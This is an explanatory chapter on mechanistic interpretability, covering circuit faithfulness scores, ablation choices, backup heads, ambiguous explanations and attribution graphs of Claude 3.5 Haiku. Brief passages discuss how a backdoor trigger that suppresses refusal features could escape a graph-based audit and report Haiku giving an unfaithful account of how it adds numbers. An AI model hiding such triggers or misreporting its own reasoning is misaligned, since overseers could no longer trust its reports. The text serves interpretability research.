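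To check these roles further, Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending fully to a name. The name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the signal to avoid "John" depends more on where the name first appeared than on the name itself. Changing the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8 per cent as much. These heads therefore seem to pass on a position in the text, which nobody could have learned from GPT-2's answers alone.

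### How a circuit gets a score of 87 per cent

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference again. If $F(M)$ is the average difference for the full model and $F(C)$ is the average with only the circuit working, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87 .$$

With the circuit alone, "Mary" is still about 22 times as likely as "John". The score depends both on the circuit and on how researchers do the ablation.

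Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, features |
| Type of component | A part's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, the value from another prompt |
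| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove the original signal, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that any two differed in at least one of these choices. For instance, researchers in one study restored the original activations inside a circuit, while Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside theirs.

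Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as connections between heads at particular words, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, still using averages at the specified positions, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the ablation removed connections that weakened that preference. Ablating every token position lowered the score, and calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.

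Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.5/3.25, or 77 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 67 and 200 per cent, which average 133 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, they got substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

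Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts. The average is a poor guide to how far to trust the circuit's prediction of GPT-2's answer to a particular sentence.

### What the ablation asks the circuit to do

Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test the circuit on different tasks. Replacing the other heads' activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only needs to select the right one. Setting those activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also determine that the next word is a name. Neither test is wrong, but the circuits that pass them may differ.

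Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so researchers know exactly how they work. One of them calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so a circuit tested this way can leave the connection out. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so a circuit tested that way must include the connection.

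In an earlier study, researchers tested three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods ablated parts of the model by substituting values from other prompts, but the researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none of the methods found it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then compared all three with the circuit that matches the methods' own kind of ablation. All three found that circuit perfectly.

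Swapping in a value from another prompt can also add misleading information. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to zero because those activations favoured the wrong answer.

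### Scores that researchers can compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tried to make results comparable by fixing the corrupted prompts for four tasks and using the same kind of ablation for every method. They also rescaled the score:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model now scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

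A larger circuit can score better just by containing more of the model, so the benchmark tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. One summary measure is the average of $f$ across these sizes, which rewards methods for finding components that help the answer. The other is the average gap between $f$ and 1, so a circuit that scores 130 per cent does as badly as one that scores 70 per cent. This second measure suits researchers who want to find everything that affects the answer, including components that make it worse.

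For the indirect object task in GPT-2, random circuits had an average gap of 0.75 and the best methods about 0.02 or 0.03. For a harder set of school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits had a gap of 0.74 and the best method 0.18. The methods clearly find connections that matter. Several of the best ones use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once, which is much faster than patching them one by one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a contest based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

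A common standard makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the chosen ablation suits a particular question. Researchers can also score a circuit more leniently than they intend. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but none of A's other connections. Many tests still leave all of A's connections working. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects circuits for a copying task. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, leaving the extra connections working raised the accuracy of one core set of connections from about 12 per cent to about 97 per cent.

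### When removing a part changes nothing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that do most to raise the logit of "Mary" directly, GPT-2's logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the eight backup name movers took over. Four of these backups had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but the other four had not. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

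Bayat Makou and colleagues describe similar findings elsewhere. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off important attention heads, other heads increased their contributions. They named this the Hydra effect.

Switching components off can mislead researchers. For example, suppose heads A and B each detect that "Mary" is the answer, and a later component adds 4 to the logit difference if at least one of them sends it a signal.

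| Working heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the difference from 4 to 0. Restoring heads would avoid this mistake, because with both switched off, switching either one on raises the difference from 0 to 4. But if the later component needed signals from both heads, restoring just one would have no effect, even though removing just one would.

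Later layers can also compensate when the removed head was the only one contributing. Suppose that only A normally contributes, and that B, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing from a total of 4. Removing A still leaves the total at 4. A researcher could distinguish this case from the one in the table by recording B's output before and after the removal, but not by looking only at the final answer.

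Real networks have too many components to test every combination. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Combinations of MLPs matter too. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 could still do the task well after they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do it at all after they removed all of them except the first. Their circuit consists only of attention heads, so it does not explain what the MLPs contribute.

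This may also be why exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately, did not always score highest in the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit and tested how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, the best gradient method scored 0.81 and exact patching scored 0.28. They suggest two possible reasons: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several.

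### Testing whether a circuit is complete

In the two-head example, a circuit that contains only A has a perfect faithfulness score, and so does one that contains only B. Neither is a complete account of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| .$$

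If the circuit contains only A and the researcher removes A, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0, but the full model's stays at 4 because B still works. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

The indirect object circuit behaved much like the full model when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, from both. They then searched for the sets whose removal would produce the largest mismatch between the circuit and the model. The worst set gave an incompleteness score of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The sets found by this search mostly mixed different kinds of head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

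One circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another and still be the worse explanation. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, so it would score at least 97 per cent on faithfulness, compared with 87 per cent for the larger circuit. But removing random sets of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was less complete.

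### Many circuits for one behaviour

If backup routes are common, researchers who search the same model twice may find different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from a sequence of unrelated words earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran the search three times for each model on each of five word sets, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits.

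In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range. Yet each circuit worked about as well on data from another search as on its own. The circuits for rare and common words also looked different, but they may not be separate mechanisms. When the researchers added the connections found for only one frequency range to a core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other ranges improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as it did on that range, across the five models.

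The tests could have been too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to give a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. The same tests detected the difference between these two rules. The main result still covers only small models and simple tasks, and the circuits treat all token positions alike, so there could be separate mechanisms at a finer level. But the result shows that different circuits are poor evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

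Most of the heads known to carry out copying, including the induction heads, belonged to the shared core. "Find the earlier copy and repeat what came next" is therefore a reasonable description of all 75 circuits, even though their connections differ.

### Incompatible explanations of a tiny network

In other cases, explanations disagree about the steps of the calculation. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

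Several formulas compute XOR from simpler steps, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". These two always give the same answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When both inputs are 1, the expressions in brackets are both true in the first formula and both false in the second.

In one tiny network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations in which every neuron behaved like a consistent logical step. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity matched the steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total. Together, the two methods produced 45,702 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

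One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5. Both interpretations fit unless the rest of the network rules out one of these thresholds.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases could show an explanation to be wrong. A language model does a huge number of tasks, which should rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this, since the number of explanations fell as they trained networks on more tasks, up to four. But widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of their networks had only one. Language models have far more tasks and neurons, so these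 results do not settle whether explanations of them would be more or less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Matching an algorithm to any network

Researchers who start with an algorithm usually test it with a form of activation patching. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as people do. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, patching its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. The share of such patches that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method reached 65 per cent at its best layer, so it seems that either the hypothesis is only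 partly right or the method found only part of the carry.

A model probably doesn't store the carry in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, one or more of which should represent the carry. They change only the numbers that should represent the carry, then convert the whole set back into activations. The map is usually linear, so it can rotate the activations but not do more complicated calculations.

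*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, the method can succeed with any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that the layers lose no information about the input, that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer, and that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer. Because the map does this computation itself, the method's success is not evidence of how the network normally calculates.

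The experiments also included networks that could not do the task at all. On the indirect object task, with a powerful map, an algorithm that first checks the order of the names and then chooses one matched Pythia models with random weights 100 per cent of the time. This result is misleading in the same way as a probe that finds sentiment in a random version of BERT, even though this method intervenes on the network instead of only reading from it.

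Two useful safeguards are to test a map on new examples and to allow only linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the examples. Linear maps also followed the models' real abilities more closely, and came near perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model. But the restriction to linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, and researchers have found some features that models store nonlinearly. A linear map could miss such a feature, while a map powerful enough to find it might also find it in a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how powerful the map should be.

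### When several explanations are good enough

Many researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which differ in their basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view.

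This is a good reply when the explanations predict the same results for every intervention. The two formulations of mechanics do, but the circuits in the two-head example do not. One circuit contains only A and the other only B. They produce the same output on every prompt, but they predict different results if someone removes A. If the heads produced instructions for making a weapon instead of the name "Mary", a developer who relied on the first circuit would delete A and wrongly expect the model to stop producing the instructions.

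*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why several explanations fit. If the method allows almost any explanation, as with Sutter and colleagues' maps, researchers should restrict what counts as an explanation. If the network has several working pathways, they need more targeted interventions, such as removing A and B together.

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict behaviour on new kinds of prompt. The indirect object circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 to make more mistakes if both names did. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John"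 instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what happens inside GPT-2 when it makes this mistake.

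## Attribution graphs of large models

The indirect object circuit leaves out the MLP layers, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces steps through the MLP layers of a commercial model. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

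### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Each feature $k$ reads the residual stream at one layer, $\ell_k$, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$f_k = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(e_k \cdot x^{(\ell_k)}\big), \qquad \hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k:\,\ell_k \le \ell} f_k\, d_k^{(\ell)} .$$

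Here $x^{(\ell_k)}$ is the stream that the feature reads, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat y^{(\ell)}$ close to the real MLP output $y^{(\ell)}$ at every layer and penalizes feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model.

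The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. If it runs on its own, it drifts away from the original because errors in one layer affect the next. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore run the original model on it and record the attention weights, the scaling factors each layer uses, and the difference between $y^{(\ell)}$ and $\hat y^{(\ell)}$ at every layer and position. In the replacement model, they hold the attention weights and scaling factors fixed and add the differences back as error terms. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

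With attention and scaling fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly $t$ responds to what $s$ writes, whether that arrives directly through the stream or through attention heads. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Its total input is 8, and half of it comes from "Texas". The error term has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that 1 any further back.

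Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges into each node and rescale their sizes to add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path from a node to the answer, and add up the results to get the node's influence. If the "Austin" feature supplies half of the input to the logit of "Austin", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to that feature, this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.25. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Texas" to the logit would raise it to 0.35. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

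The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

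Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route because the graph predicted a specific wrong answer. The result doesn't show how much that route normally contributes compared with the shortcut, especially as some swaps with places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention.

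### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In another experiment, Haiku had to continue a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led to "habit".

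Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and boosting a "green" feature from another poem changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a "peaceful night". The scoring may have been a little generous, since the researchers counted a line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit".

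Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. The graphs alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, but the graph showed a different method.

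| Step | Haiku's own account | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5 | Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5" |
| Size | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A parallel path estimates that the sum is near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The two paths combine to give 95 |

The estimate can be rough because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. Suppressing the features for the size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The interventions are therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for an exact account of how the paths combine.

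Haiku correctly explained that the last digit depends on adding 6 and 9, but it also described a carrying step, which does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The explanation is another case of plausible but unfaithful written reasoning, although a carrying step could still be hidden in an error term or a pruned node.

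The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts. In a list of academic references, it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number. Replacing this feature with features for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### How much the interventions confirm

These tests are less independent of the graph than they seem. The edges come from the original model's weights, so if researchers boost a feature while holding attention fixed, its direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph. Later effects, particularly on the answer, are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the layers where an intervention worked best, and often had to push features well beyond their normal activity.

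They ran a broader check by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

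A cross-layer transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps than the model uses. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder gathered the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but it would hide the reinforcement if the original model uses it.

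### What a graph can leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these successes. If an auditor made graphs for 100 prompts and saw no sign of deception, perhaps 75 of the graphs would have been uninformative, so the auditor could not conclude that the model had no deceptive plan on those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that using their methods to look for problems and finding none would provide only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

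A second gap concerns the dictionary. Without error terms to correct it, the replacement model for the 18-layer research model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still cites the 50 per cent figure. With a mismatch this large, researchers cannot rule out that the model uses important computation outside the dictionary.

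The error terms in a graph show how much is missing on a particular prompt, and researchers measure this in two ways. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and features instead of error terms. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from tokens and features, completeness is 0.8, but the traceable share falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

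| Graphs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, cross-layer, 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, per-layer, 100 prompts | 0.894 | 0.577 |

The last two rows come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which presents an improved way of training transcoders. The two studies used different prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Even with the newer transcoder, about 38 per cent of the influence on the answer came from error terms.

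Attribution graphs can explain much less when the prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. They also could not have ruled out any particular cause, such as a suspicion that the request was a test.

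Pruning removes more of the calculation. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. The simplified diagrams in the two papers are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in a similar study using SAE features, the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

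A small graph may also explain the most likely answer better than it explains rare ones. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a network, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the top of the next-token distribution. A pruned graph therefore cannot rule out a second route to an answer, or other parts of the model that support a different answer.

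Even an unpruned graph omits inactive features, though a model may give an answer because certain features are inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan shows the features that promote "basketball" but not the suppressed "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

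Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but they have tens of millions to choose from. Suppose a secret phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests by suppressing its refusal features. The graph would show the features that produced the harmful answer but not the suppressed refusal features, so it cannot support a claim that nothing was suppressed.

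### Why a head attended where it did

The largest gap in the original method came from holding attention fixed. The graphs show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that position. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that it answered "B" because it had copied information from option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of several methods for tracing features.

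If the user had also hinted at B, the graph could look much the same whether Haiku knew the date or followed the hint, so it would not rule out the hint's influence.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. If the streams at the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ are sums of feature vectors, $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b v_b$, then a head's score before softmax is

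$$\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sum_{a,b} \frac{(u_a W_Q)\cdot(v_b W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. In practice, the sums also include a constant and an error term. With 200 features at each position, a single score involves 40,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest terms.

For the question about the war, "correct answer" features on option B made the heads that copied the answer's letter attend to that option. When the researchers suppressed those features at B and added them at A or C, Haiku changed its answer to the option where they had added them. But when they tried to learn how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct, error terms hid the information that came from the question.

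The extension also explained how Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. The old graph showed only that Haiku copied "Sally". The new one showed that the heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from what the heads could match, Haiku gave generic aunt names instead. To get this result, they had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensated, as in the Hydra effect.

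When Haiku was asked whether a banana was a certain colour, some attention heads attended strongly to "banana" if the colour was right, and others did if it was wrong. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

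Kamath and colleagues' method needs SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may apply only to the prompt studied. It also has no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into features in another way and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

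### Graphs of other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs of open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free software library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders. The computing time needed to train these transcoders is an obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger dictionary. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, though the method still holds attention fixed and relies on experts to pick out the final circuit.

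Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 small, on a task for which an earlier study had already found a circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The replacement model agreed with GPT-2 on 59 per cent of tokens, and many of its features were interpretable. The earlier study had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year, whatever that year is. But the most influential feature behind one likely answer mostly promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. The transcoder seems to have divided the calculation differently from the neurons.

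In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a model's representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words before it. In one task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of such cases, while the smallest ones always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that often chose the wrong article.

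The results for poems only partly matched those for Haiku. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that line's rhyming sound and boosted those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the lines the models had written during this intervention. If the models had been writing towards the new rhyme, these lines should have made that rhyme easier to produce than the original lines did, but there was no clear difference.

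Qwen3 therefore seems to do little backward planning in couplets. The result is not conclusive, because the automatic rule for finding rhyming features missed a fair number of them, and the largest model sometimes had features for a specific word shortly before a phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also note that the circuits for two-step questions in Gemma 2, a much smaller model than Claude, look similar to Claude's. Some findings may carry over between models better than others.

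### From one prompt to a general behaviour

Each graph explains one token on one prompt, rather than a behaviour in general, because its error terms and attention weights come from that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the field's goal as finding a circuit that is valid everywhere, and they accept that their method does not achieve it.

Comparing graphs is difficult because a model may use different features for what seems to be the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Pruning can also hide features that prompts have in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups shared by all three languages, 20 were active on every prompt, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

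Grouping the features by hand also limits how many graphs anyone can compare. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of this work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the need for feature labels by training a classifier on the structure of many graphs to predict whether a step of written reasoning is correct. This method looks for patterns that recur across prompts, but a pattern that predicts errors doesn't by itself explain how the model makes them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how an attention head behaves across a wide range of texts.

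A more direct approach uses the part of the connection between two features that is the same on every prompt. For features $s$ and $t$, this is

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{(\ell)}\Big)\cdot e_t .$$

Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a general graph with addition. They took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most of the connections between them made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into one for sums that end in 5. However, the graph covers a narrow task and leaves out connections that run through attention heads.

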